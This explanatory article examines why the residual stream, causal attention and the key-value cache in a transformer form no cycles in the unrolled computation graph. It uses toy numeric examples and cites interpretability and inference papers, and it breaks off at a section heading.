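# Why residual streams and causal attention contain no cycles in a transformer

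## What a transformer computes and what counts as a loop

A transformer is a type of neural network and the standard design for large language models. Given a piece of text, it computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. Explanations of transformers often use terms that suggest loops. Layers are said to read from a stream and write back to it, positions in the text to attend to one another, and a cache to carry earlier results forward. Whether any of these terms describes a real loop depends on which values the transformer computes from which others, and on what "loop" means, since people use the word for at least four different things.

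### From text to probabilities

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A token's position is its place in the input sequence. Each token has its own row in a table of numbers learned in training. That row is a vector called the token's embedding, which was 512 numbers long in the original transformer. The simplest designs add a second vector that depends only on the position, so that word order makes a difference.

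The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, which many textbooks call blocks. A small model may have 12 layers, and the largest GPT-3 has 96 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). In each layer, an attention step first brings information into each position from other positions. Then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to the position's vector instead of replacing it.

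Write h[l,t] for the vector at position t after l layers, and call it a state, so that h[0,t] is the embedding. Layer l then computes

m = h[l−1,t] + Attention(h[l−1,1], …, h[l−1,t])

h[l,t] = m + MLP(m)

where m is just the sum halfway through the layer. If the old state is (1, 2), the attention step yields (0.5, −1) and the MLP yields (0, 3), the new state is (1.5, 4). Most current models also rescale each vector before the attention step and before the MLP. That operation, layer norm, uses only the numbers in the one vector, so attention remains the only part of a layer through which one position can affect another.

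The residual stream is the succession of states at one position, h[0,t], h[1,t], h[2,t] and so on. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an attempt to reverse-engineer very small transformers. The paper describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. In an older description of the same addition, each component's input skips past the component along a residual connection and is added to its output. Jurafsky and Martin find the stream the clearer picture. Both descriptions have the same equations, so choosing one over the other doesn't affect whether the computation contains loops.

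### Attention and the causal mask

Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" probably refers to either the chicken or the road, so the model should use the states at "chicken" and "road" when it computes the next state for "it". Attention calculates how much of each state to bring in.

Three learned matrices turn each state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute a position's next state, the layer compares that position's query with the key of each position it may attend to. It multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the number of entries to keep the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 1 become weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The attention output is the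 sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a last matrix brings it back to the length of the state. A layer has several attention heads (eight in the original transformer), which do this in parallel with different matrices, and it combines their results.

Attention as described so far lets a position draw on the tokens that come after it. In training, the model could then copy the next token from the input instead of predicting it from the earlier ones. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Each position can then attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In the chicken sentence, the state at "it" is the same whether the text continues with "was too tired", where "it" means the chicken, or "was too wide", where "it" means the road.

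After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The whole run, from input tokens to next-token probabilities, is called a forward pass. Within a layer, the model can compute the new states at all positions at the same time, since none of them depends on another, but it has to compute the layers in order.

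A program generates text by running the model repeatedly. Jurafsky and Martin show a model that, given the context "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks "all", appends it to the context, runs the model on the longer text, picks "the", and so on. This is clearly repetition, but a lot of confusion about transformers starts with the separate question of what passes from one run to the next.

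### Computation graphs, folded and unrolled

A computation graph has one node for each computed value and an arrow from each value to the values computed directly from it. A cycle is a path of arrows that returns to the node it started from. A directed graph with no cycles is acyclic.

A transformer with two positions and one layer has four nodes if we leave out the halfway sums. The nodes h[0,1] and h[0,2] are at the bottom, with h[1,1] and h[1,2] directly above them. Two arrows go straight up, from h[0,1] to h[1,1] and from h[0,2] to h[1,2]. A third goes diagonally from h[0,1] to h[1,2] because position 2 attends to position 1. There is no arrow from h[0,2] to h[1,1] because the mask prevents position 1 from attending to position 2. Every arrow goes from the bottom row to the top row, so no path is longer than one step and none returns to its start. Adding an arrow from h[1,2] back to h[0,1]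 would create a cycle, and neither node could be computed because computing each would require the other first.

This graph is unrolled, meaning it has a separate node for every step, layer and position. A model with 96 layers and a thousand tokens of input would need nearly a hundred thousand nodes, so diagrams of real models usually show a folded graph, in which several steps or positions share a node.

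Merging nodes in the four-node drawing can create cycles without changing the computation, and whether it does depends partly on which nodes are merged. If each position gets a single node, the vertical arrow at each position begins and ends at the same node, which creates two cycles, and the diagonal becomes an ordinary arrow from position 1 to position 2. If each layer gets a single node instead, all three arrows run from layer 0 to layer 1, and there is no cycle.

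Folded graphs are still valid. In *Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville use them to define recurrent networks, which compute each state from the previous one by applying the same rule at every step. A cycle in such a graph represents the influence of a variable's present value on its own value at a future time step, and a black square on the arrow marks a delay of one step. They call the folded graph succinct and the unrolled graph an explicit description of which computations to perform. A folded graph misleads only when the reader forgets the black square or the diagram omits it.

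A simple recurrent network can be unrolled only along time, but a transformer can be unrolled in more than one direction. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three orderings: the layers from bottom to top, the input steps from left to right, and the successive runs during generation. The last two are easy to confuse because, in ordinary use, a new run and a new input token arrive together. Anyone who reports a loop in a transformer should be able to name the ordering it runs along.

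### Four meanings of "loop"

In the strictest sense, a loop is a cycle among values, where a value depends on itself, either directly or through other values. Suppose a = b + 1 and b = a/2. Neither can be computed first because each depends on the other. The equations have a solution (a = 2 and b = 1), but you find it by solving them simultaneously, not by evaluating them in order. If a model's unrolled graph contained a cycle, the values in that cycle couldn't be computed in order either.

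Programmers use "loop" differently, to mean an instruction that the machine carries out repeatedly. A program that adds up 4, 7 and 9 repeats the line "total = total + next number". The name "total" appears on both sides, but it refers to a storage place that holds 0, then 4, then 11, then 20. Each value after the first is computed from the one before, and none depends on itself. Transformer code contains loops of this kind. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, compares training a transformer to a single for-loop over the layers, and training a recurrent network to two nested for-loops, over layers and positions. The comparison is useful for understanding how much work has to happen in sequence, but it doesn't establish whether any value depends on itself.

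"Loop" can also mean that one function is applied several times, each time to its own last output. Doubling repeatedly from 3 gives 3, 6, 12, 24. The rule stays the same, but the numbers still form a chain. Goodfellow and his co-authors make the point in general terms in *Sequence Modeling*. They define a state s(t) as f(s(t−1)), which is recurrent because the definition refers back to itself. Written out for three steps, it becomes s(3) = f(f(s(1))). They note that this expression contains no recurrence and can be represented by an ordinary acyclic graph.

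A cycle in the computation is different from a loop in a program. A program may repeat the line "apply the next layer" 96 times, but in a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so each repetition applies a different function. Within a layer, the model applies the same MLP at every position in parallel, without feeding the output at one position into the MLP at the next. Some models, called looped transformers, do send their states through the same layers repeatedly. The effects of sharing layers this way are a separate question.

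Finally, "loop" can mean a process that settles on an answer. An old method for finding the square root of 2 repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and after that they hardly change. The square root of 2 is a fixed point of the rule, meaning a number that the rule leaves unchanged. Of all the harmless meanings of "loop", this one looks most like a cycle, because a fixed point satisfies an equation with x on both sides. But the calculation is a chain of guesses that ends when they are close enough. The two equations above can be solved the same way. If we start with a guess of 0 for a, compute b, and use it to compute a again, the values of a go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. The equations contain a cycle, but the calculation that solves them doesn't, because each new value is computed only from earlier ones.

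Repeating a rule doesn't guarantee that the results converge. Repeated doubling, for example, gives 3, 6, 12, 24 and keeps growing. A sequence can also converge on an answer while using a new rule at each step. On the iterative-inference view, successive layers of a residual network refine one estimate in this way.

Under these definitions, unrolling turns even a recurrent network into an acyclic graph, so the absence of cycles doesn't by itself distinguish a transformer from a recurrent network. The difference must lie in which arrows the unrolled graphs contain, and in particular in whether a result from deep in the stack, or from the same layer one position earlier, can feed the next position's state. Mozer and his co-authors describe the standard transformer as purely feedforward, where each layer's output at a position depends only on what lies directly below it, or below and to the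 left.

### Descriptions that mislead

Three ways of talking account for most of the confusion. All of them are sensible shorthand that experts use without coming to harm.

The first apparent loop comes from layers writing back to a shared stream. A layer reads its input from the stream and writes its output to it, so if we treat the stream as a single object, the output seems to return to where the input came from. A diagram with one node for the stream and one for the layer would then have arrows in both directions, which form a cycle.

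Under a causal mask, no position can attend to later positions. People nevertheless speak of positions looking at each other, and Jurafsky and Martin write that attention "looks at all the neighboring tokens in the context". Taken literally, this wording suggests mutual dependence, with the states at "road" and "because" each requiring the other to be computed first. It also leaves out which layer's states supply the keys and values.

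"Memory that persists" can mean two things in a transformer. The first is information in the residual stream, which persists from layer to layer at one position. Elhage and colleagues write that information added to the stream persists unless another layer deletes it, and they liken the stream's dimensions to memory. The second is the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that the model doesn't have to recompute them during generation. In *information flow in transformers*, the cache appears as a row of memory blocks, each with one cell per position. The word "memory" makes both sound like the state of a recurrent network, which the model keeps revising as it reads. Whether the cache works that way depends on whether anything changes a cell once it has been filled.

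The residual stream and attention come first because both act within a single forward pass. The cache and the generated tokens come next because they matter only when the model runs more than once. Recurrent connections and shared weights follow as contrasting cases, where some of the loop language is accurate. The claim that layers refine an estimate comes after these because it concerns what the layers have learned to do with their inputs, which a diagram of the connections can't show.

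## Checking residual connections and attention for cycles

To test for cycles, we draw the unrolled computation graph, naming each value once, and look for a way to number the values so that the number rises along every arrow. If such a numbering exists, the graph has no cycle, because a cycle would lead back to its starting value, whose number would then have to be larger than itself.

We can search for a numbering mechanically. Values with no inputs get 0. Then, one at a time, each value whose inputs all have numbers gets one more than the largest of them. This continues until either every value has a number or every remaining value has an unnumbered input. In the second case, the graph contains a cycle. We can step back from a remaining value to an unnumbered input, then to an unnumbered input of that one, and so on. Because the graph is finite, we eventually reach a value we have already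 visited.

A toy transformer with three tokens and two layers makes this easy to check by hand. Each state is a single number instead of a vector, and the embeddings are 1, 2 and 4. Each layer adds to a position's state half the mean of the states that position can attend to, which amounts to attention with equal weights and no MLP. Under the causal mask, position 1 attends only to itself, so its state goes from 1 to 1.5. Position 2 attends to positions 1 and 2, whose mean state is 1.5, so its state goes from 2 to 2.75. Position 3 attends to all three, so its state goes from 4 to about 5.167. The second layer applies the same rule to the new states and produces 2.25, 3.8125 and about 6.736.

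That makes nine values. If we number the embeddings 0, the results of layer 1 as 1 and the results of layer 2 as 2, every arrow leads to a value numbered one higher than the value it starts from.

### Numbering the values in a real layer

A real layer computes several values on the way from one state to the next, and each needs its own name. For layer l+1 at position t, let a be the attention output, m the halfway sum and p the MLP output:

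a[l+1,t] = Attention(h[l,1], …, h[l,t])

m[l+1,t] = h[l,t] + a[l+1,t]

p[l+1,t] = MLP(m[l+1,t])

h[l+1,t] = m[l+1,t] + p[l+1,t]

Combining these updates gives h[l+1,t] = h[l,t] + a[l+1,t] + p[l+1,t]. If we draw only the states, every arrow runs from some h[l,u] to some h[l+1,t]. The layer index therefore rises along every arrow, so no path can return to the state where it started, and the graph has no cycles.

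To include the values between states, we can number h[l,t] as 4l, and a, m and p in layer l+1 as 4l+1, 4l+2 and 4l+3. The next state is then 4l+4, which fits the same rule because it equals 4(l+1). Attention takes in states numbered 4l, whatever their positions, and produces a value numbered 4l+1. The two residual connections run from 4l to 4l+2 and from 4l+2 to 4l+4. The other arrows each go up by one. Every arrow therefore leads to a higher number, however many layers the model has.

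Queries, keys and values can be numbered 4l+¼, and attention weights 4l+½. A layer computes all its keys from the incoming states, so none of them depends on anything the layer outputs. The arrow from one position's key to another position's output therefore goes from a lower number to a higher one, although the names "layer 5's keys" and "layer 5's output" make it seem to run sideways within the layer.

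Swapping the order of attention and the MLP within a layer does not create a cycle. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on what adding to the stream does and doesn't imply, puts the MLP first, and the same numbering works in either order. The language of reading and writing that Elhage and colleagues introduced can suggest a loop because it calls both a layer's input and its output "the stream". With indices, they are separate states: layer l+1 reads h[l,t], and its additions produce h[l+1,t].

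### Code that looks circular

Programmers often write a residual connection as

x = x + f(x)

The line "x = x + f(x)" is an assignment, like "total = total + next number". The program computes the right-hand side from the current x and stores the result under the same name. If f(x) = 0.5x and x starts at 1, running the line once gives 1.5 and running it again gives 2.25, the same numbers as at position 1 in the toy transformer.

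If the line is instead read as an equation, x must equal one and a half times itself, so x can only be 0. More generally, the equation x = x + f(x) holds only where f(x) = 0, meaning the layer adds nothing. Running a transformer doesn't involve looking for such a point. Even if a layer happens to add almost nothing to some state, the output is still a later value computed from an earlier one.

Indexing the updates removes the ambiguity, since x[1] = x[0] + f(x[0]) and then x[2] = x[1] + f(x[1]). The program may overwrite x[0] with x[1] to save memory, but the computation graph still has a separate node for each value, even when they share a storage location.

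A related mistake is possible in code for attention. The line X = X + Attention(X), where X holds the states at all positions, calculates every addition from the old states before it changes any of them. If a program instead updated the toy transformer's positions one at a time, from left to right, the calculation for position 2 would use 1.5 instead of 1 for position 1 and give 2.875 instead of 2.75. That program would compute a different network, in which a layer's result at one position is an input to the same layer's result at the next.

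### Attention with and without the mask

So far the numbering hasn't used the causal mask. The arrows into layer l+1 come from layer l whichever positions they start from, so removing the mask can't create a cycle. Some models have no causal mask, such as Google's BERT, which processes a whole text at once instead of generating one. In the toy version without a mask, every position adds half the mean of all three states.

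| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 1, with mask | 1.5 | 2.75 | 5.167 |
| Layer 1, no mask | 2.167 | 3.167 | 5.167 |
| Layer 2, with mask | 2.25 | 3.8125 | 6.736 |
| Layer 2, no mask | 3.917 | 4.917 | 6.917 |

Positions 1 and 2 now affect each other. The 2.167 at position 1 depends on the 2 at position 2, and the 3.167 at position 2 depends on the 1 at position 1. Each new state is computed from the other position's embedding, not its new state, so neither has to be computed first. Over two layers, position 1 can influence position 2 and be influenced in return, along the path h[0,1] → h[1,2] → h[2,1]. This path starts and ends at the same position, but the value there changes from 1 to 3.917. The path becomes a cycle only in a folded graph, which has one node per position.

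Position 3 attends to every position with or without the mask, so its layer 1 result is 5.167 in both cases. Its layer 2 results differ because the mask changes the layer 1 states of positions 1 and 2, which position 3 attends to in layer 2.

Every arrow goes up one layer, and with the mask no arrow goes to the left, so you can compute the toy transformer in two orders. You can go layer by layer, or you can finish position 1 (1, 1.5, 2.25), then position 2 (2, 2.75, 3.8125), then position 3, and get identical numbers. Training goes layer by layer, since the whole text is available from the start, while generation has to go position by position. Without the mask, only the layer-by-layer order works, because you can't compute position 1 past layer 1 until you know the other tokens.

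### Designs in which the layer number fails

The layer index works for the standard transformer, but other numberings can also rule out cycles. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which each finished position stores a weighted sum of its states at all layers, and every layer at later positions attends to these sums. This creates a path from the top layer at position 1 to the bottom layer at position 2, and the layer index falls along it. We can instead number by position first and layer second, so that the states at position 1 get 0, 1 and 2, their weighted sum gets 2.5, and the states at position 2 get 3, 4 and 5. These numbers rise along every edge, so the unrolled graph has no cycle either, although the model can no longer compute one layer at a time for all positions.

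*Layer-Condensed KV Cache for Efficient Inference of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a design with a real cycle. To save memory, the model keeps keys and values only from the top layer, and all the layers below use those. Since a token also attends to itself, its lower layers would need its own top-layer keys and values, which the model can't compute until the lower layers have finished. The steps can't be numbered so that each comes after its inputs, because the top layer would need both a higher and a lower number than the layers below it at the same position.

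The toy transformer shows how bad this can be. At position 1, which sees only itself, the two layers become

h[1,1] = 1 + 0.5 × h[2,1]

h[2,1] = h[1,1] + 0.5 × h[2,1]

The second equation makes h[2,1] twice h[1,1]. Substituting that into the first gives h[1,1] = 1 + h[1,1], which no number satisfies. The paper's remedy is to stop each token from attending to itself and to use zeros for the first token, which then has nothing to attend to. Position 1 stays at 1, position 2 goes from 2 to 2.5 to 3, and position 3 goes from 4 to 5 to 6. Numbering by position first now works, and the change didn't hurt performance in the paper's experiments.

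### What can affect what

In a standard transformer with a causal mask, each arrow raises the layer by one and never lowers the position. These changes add up along a path, so h[l,t] can affect another state h[m,u] only if m > l and u ≥ t.

Whenever both conditions hold, there is also a path, which goes straight up at position t until one layer below m and then takes the last arrow across to position u. Without a path there can be no effect, but a path doesn't guarantee a noticeable one, since the attention weight on an arrow may be tiny or several effects may cancel.

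In the masked example, h[1,2] is 2.75. Raising it by 1 raises h[2,2] by 1.25 and h[2,3] by about 0.167. It has no effect on h[2,1], which is further left, or on h[1,3], which is further right but in the same layer.

The condition on positions means that adding text at the end never changes the states of the text before it. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), a paper on computing a text's keys and values before any question about it, proves this by induction. The embeddings of the earlier tokens don't depend on what follows. If the states at those positions are the same with and without the added text up to some layer, then the next layer has the same inputs there and produces the same outputs. The proof requires a causal mask and a position encoding that depends only on each token's index, not on the total length of the text.

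The condition on layers is just as strict, but the effects of a change can still be complicated when it holds. Although each state is the sum of everything added so far, adding a vector v to a middle state doesn't just add v to the final one. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. Everything the model added before that point stays the same, but every later attention step and MLP works from a changed input, so its contribution, which is a nonlinear function of that input, may change too.

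### Many paths, no loops

Three paths lead from h[0,1] to h[2,3], through h[1,1], h[1,2] or h[1,3], depending on which layers move the information to the right. Only one path leads from h[0,3] to h[2,3], straight up through h[1,3].

A path from h[l,t] to h[m,u] passes through m−l−1 intermediate states, and the positions along it can only stay the same or increase. The number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(m−l−1+u−t, u−t). For two layers and two positions, that is C(3,2) = 3. For a model with 96 layers and two tokens ten positions apart, it is C(105,10), or about 29 trillion, and each of those paths has exactly 96 arrows. None of them visits a state twice, because that would require returning to a lower layer, and every arrow leads to a higher one.

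The toy transformer is simple enough to add up what the paths carry. Each arrow multiplies what passes along it by a fixed number. The arrow from position 1 to itself multiplies by 1.5, the one from position 1 to position 2 by ¼, the ones from positions 1 and 2 to position 3 by ⅙, and the one from position 3 to itself by 7/6. The three paths from h[0,1] to h[2,3] therefore carry

- 1.5 × ⅙ = 0.25 through h[1,1]
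- ¼ × ⅙ ≈ 0.042 through h[1,2]
- ⅙ × 7/6 ≈ 0.194 through h[1,3]

The total is about 0.486. Changing the first embedding from 1 to 2 raises the last state by that amount, from 6.736 to 7.222.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for real transformers in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They put an upper limit on how sensitive the last position's final state is to each input token. The limit is a sum over these same paths, weighted by the attention along them. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed and layer norm as a constant. They expect the last token's information to be the easiest to lose, because it has a single path and earlier tokens have many. Their test on Google's Gemini 1.5 fits this. When they asked for the final digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, the model started answering "one" at a length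 of around 300. It did considerably better when the zero came first.

However, an embedding with more paths doesn't necessarily have more influence. In the toy example, the last embedding's only path carries (7/6)² ≈ 1.361, almost three times as much as the first embedding's three paths together. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), which also treats attention as paths in a directed graph, proves that in a deep stack under a causal mask, the context each token takes in converges exponentially towards the first token. Similarly, the first embedding in the toy model accounts for 11% of the total multiplier at position 3 after one layer and 22% after two, and it would reach about 76% after ten.

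*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) gives a different count because it ignores positions and treats each residual connection as a fork, where information goes either through the layer's function or around it. With n layers there are 2ⁿ paths, the longest of which passes through n functions. The paper calls the equation for a layer recursive and "unravels" it into a branching drawing in which the same function appears many times, but the network runs each function only once. For two layers, the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). The network computes f₁(x) once and uses it in both places. The test for cycles therefore begins by naming every value once.

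### Why a deep result can come too late

Because m must be greater than l, if the model computes a result only in its deeper layers, later positions can use that result only in layers that are deeper still.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The user says that Fred took the day off, pulled out a fishing pole and drove to the bank, and asks whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model's answer is about a river bank. The user then asks whether Fred is likely to find an ATM at this bank, and the model replies that it is highly likely.

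In their explanation, the state at "bank" starts as a mixture of the two meanings and settles on the river bank at, say, layer 6. The settled meaning isn't available to later tokens in layers 1 to 5. Strictly speaking, layer 6 can't use it either, because its inputs are layer 5's outputs, so layer 7 is the first that can. By then, the later tokens may already have combined the ambiguous "bank" with "ATM".

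The evidence comes from *Racing Thoughts* by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024). They compare the problem to a race condition, a programming fault in which parallel processes rely on finishing in a certain order. They mainly studied Gemma-2-9B, a smaller open model from Google. A typical prompt states that the speaker is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, then asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. A second version asks whether it is a financial institution. The model scored only if it answered both correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Inserting unrelated sentences around the clue sharply reduced accuracy. The same happened with prompts that gave a country a new capital, and with prompts that implied the gender of a soldier or another professional.

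Lepori and colleagues then looked for the point where the model determines its answer. When they applied the model's output matrix to intermediate states, the eventual "yes" or "no" became visible around layer 20, about halfway up. Blocking attention to the clue in five layers at a time lowered accuracy in the first half of the model but made no difference after that. So a meaning that settles in the second half comes too late to affect the answer.

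In their most direct test, they added the missing arrow by copying the state at "bank" from a deeper layer into a shallower layer at the same position in another run. Accuracy rose on all three kinds of prompt. The copied state goes through some layers twice, so the extra processing might explain the gains. To check, they held the state fixed through the layers in between, and the gains were similar. Adding random noise instead helped only a little.

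These gains are somewhat generous because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted the pair as correct if any combination worked. The noise test also got many attempts, so the comparison is more convincing than the raw scores. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites related evidence from Biran and colleagues on questions that take two steps to answer. In that work, moving a late result back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures where the first step had finished too late.

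The model can still reach the right answer. At later tokens, it can attend directly to "fishing pole" and work out the meaning of "bank" again. In Fred's case, the model's first reply contained "river bank", so even the first layer could draw on those words when the ATM question came. Mozer and colleagues mention that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this mistake much less often. The architecture limits where the model can reuse a result, but this leads to an error only if the model hasn't learned to redo the work early enough.

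*information flow in transformers* explains that the limit lets training process a whole text in parallel. If the first layer at position 2 could use the last layer's result at position 1, training would have to finish position 1 before starting position 2. The limit still applies during generation, even though the later layers' results for earlier tokens already exist by then.

### An argument about wiped memory

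Lunt (2025) turned this limit into a much stronger claim in *my ai predictions for 2027*, arguing that language models are badly suited to deep thinking, partly because the whole model runs again for each new token with its intermediate states "completely wiped".

If we add a fourth token with embedding 8 to the masked toy example, layer 1 adds half the mean of 1, 2, 4 and 8 to it, which gives 9.875. Layer 2 then adds half the mean of 1.5, 2.75, 5.167 and 9.875, which gives about 12.286. Three of those four numbers are intermediate states from earlier tokens. The program can cache them or calculate them again with the same result, because a new token can't change them. One reader made the same correction in the discussion of the post, noting that at layer n, a new token has access to what layer n−1 produced at every earlier token.

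Lunt accepted this and narrowed the claim: the MLP calculates many more numbers internally than it outputs, and later positions can't read those internal numbers. This is true, because the internal numbers have arrows only to the MLP's own output. Another reader replied that no information is lost, because the internal numbers follow from the MLP's input and a later step could calculate them again. That is mostly right, although later positions can't read the MLP's input directly either. That input, the halfway sum m, goes only to the MLP and to the next state at its own position. Later positions can read only the states before and after the layer.

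The final argument was that layer n may have to repeat for a new token what it already did for earlier ones, since those results are available only from layer n+1 on. This follows from the condition m > l, and it is the same problem as with Fred's bank. Lunt also concluded that a longer text needs a deeper network, because each token's result comes one layer later than the previous token's. That holds only if each result has to build on the previous one. If layer 10 computes at position 5 that a text is about politics, layer 11 can read this at position 6 or position 700, over a single arrow in either case.

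Some of the corrections also went too far, such as one reader's claim that once a layer has discovered something, the information will always be available to later tokens. In *information flow in transformers*, each position reads each block of memory exactly once, at a fixed point in the computation. Only layer n+1 takes in h[n,t] directly. Deeper layers get the discovery only if it remains in the states above h[n,t], or if layer n+1 has already carried it to another position.

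## What the key-value cache stores and what generated tokens feed back

The three-position example gave 6.736 at position 3 when we computed it layer by layer. During generation, the program has to compute position by position instead, and it keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in the key-value cache. We can check whether this introduces a loop by following what the program writes to the cache and when it reads each entry.

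### Two ways of running the same model

The cache has one row per layer, and each position adds one cell to each row. The toy transformer gives all positions equal weight, so it needs no keys, and each state can serve as its own value. A cell therefore holds the state that entered the layer at that position.

| After position | Layer 1 row | Layer 2 row | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
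| 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 2.75 | 3.8125 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1.5, 2.75, 5.167 | 6.736 |

At position 3, the program stores the embedding 4 in the first row, reads 1, 2 and 4, and adds half their mean to 4 to get 5.167. It stores that in the second row, reads 1.5, 2.75 and 5.167, and gets 6.736, as before. The final states don't go into the cache because no later layer uses them.

*Information flow in transformers* calls the rows memory blocks. It describes a single function that handles one token at a time. For each block, in order, the function carries out one instruction, which writes the token's own cell and then reads all the cells up to and including that one. During generation, the function finishes each token before starting the next. In the parallel run, each token has its own copy of the function. At the first instruction, all the copies write before any of them reads, and once all have read,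 they go on together to the second.

Both runs give the same result because the program fills every cell before reading it and never changes it afterwards. The copy at position 3 reads 1.5 and 2.75 from the second row no matter how long ago the program wrote them. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that updating the cache only appends to it, so the model doesn't revise existing entries as it reads.

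### Running a model without its cache

If the cache only saves work, a program should be able to discard it and still generate the same text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each layer computes a position's keys and values from the incoming state using fixed operations. In these models, the operations include rotating each key by an angle that depends on the position. When the researchers repeated these operations on the states from a 24-token text, the results exactly matched the cached keys and values in every layer with ordinary attention.

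Each model then answered a request to explain why the sky is blue, once with the cache and once by rerunning the whole text for every new token. The program used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For each of the six models, both runs produced the same 30 tokens, and the run without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

In a third test, the researchers ran a 30-layer model on two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language spoken in France. Partway through the France run, they replaced the model's states at one layer with those from the Australia run. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", and its output probabilities were identical to those of the Australia run (a KL divergence of zero). The same happened at all 24 layers of a second model.

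The tests use very little data (one text, one request and one pair of questions), but the equations already guarantee these results. When all the states at some layer come from the Australia run, the layers above receive no other input. The tests mainly confirm that the programs compute what the equations describe.

Gemma 3-4B was an exception in a later test. In 29 of its 34 layers, a position attends only to a recent stretch of text, called a sliding window. The cache-free program didn't follow the windows' rules for masking and numbering positions, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%. The drop doesn't mean the cache held extra information, because the window rules are fixed and a program that followed them should be able to rebuild the same keys and values.

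Gemma 3-4B's cache takes 136 KB per token. Qasim and colleagues propose storing a single 5 KB state per token instead and recomputing the keys and values for all 34 layers from it. But layer 20's keys, for example, are computed from the state that enters layer 20, not from the embedding. Storing the incoming state for every layer would take 34 × 5 = 170 KB, more than the cache. With only one state per token, the program has to run the layers again, including their attention to earlier tokens. In the toy example, computing the cached 2.75 from the embedding 2 requires the 1 at position 1. The paper's prototype does recompute everything, but for that it would be enough to store the tokens themselves, which take a few bytes each.

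### Rounding, eviction and editing

Computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, calls this the "original sin" behind models that give different answers to the same input. LMSYS, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reports that the number of requests a server processes together can change how it splits up its sums, and describes a remedy, which is to use routines that add in the same order whatever that number is.

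Using a cache can also change the order of floating-point operations. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared runs with and without a cache on school maths problems, using three models and 16-bit numbers. The generated texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs, with average KL divergences above 10. Those divergences are far too large to come from rounding alone, and in the paper's own controlled rerun the divergence was only about 0.11, with the chosen token changing about 1% of the time. The two programs in the main experiment probably also differed in some other way. The rerun is more informative because switching it to 32-bit numbers reduced the divergence to about 0.00000003, and no tokens changed.

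A stored key can differ slightly from a recomputed one because of rounding, so the claim that the cache holds nothing new is strictly true only in exact arithmetic. But the rounded key is still computed from earlier values, and storing it adds no arrow back to them in the computation graph.

Some programs evict old cells from the cache to save memory, which changes later results. If we delete position 1's cells from the toy cache before running position 3, layer 1 reads only 2 and 4 and gives 5.5. Layer 2 then reads 2.75 and 5.5 and gives 7.5625 instead of 6.736. Leaving the first token out of the text would give 7.625, because position 2's cell in layer 2 would be 3 instead of 2.75. The evicted token still affects the result through the 2.75, which the program computed before the eviction. After an eviction, the cache can't be rebuilt from the remaining tokens alone.

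*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid et al., 2024) describes a rule that evicts the token with the lowest attention score from the cache at each step. This rule adds arrows to the graph, since the scores at position 3 determine what position 4 can read in the same layer. But these arrows all lead to later positions, and none leads to a lower layer.

Their models predicted the text of books almost as well with an eighth of the cache as with all of it. Answering questions about research papers required half the cache. Qasim and colleagues also tested this rule, along with four others, and found that at most 28% of the generated tokens matched those of the full model. The two findings are compatible, because one different word early on can change every word after it without making the text worse.

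Compressing the cache by storing its numbers with fewer digits has the same kind of effect as rounding. Editing the cache doesn't create a cycle either. Suppose a program uses the result at position 3 to change a stored 2.75 to 3. Position 3 has already read 2.75, so its result stays at 6.736, and only later positions read the new value. The graph needs two nodes for this cell, one for its value before the edit and one for its value after. Position 3 reads from the first node and its arrow leads to the second, so no path returns to position 3.

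### The token as a path from top to bottom

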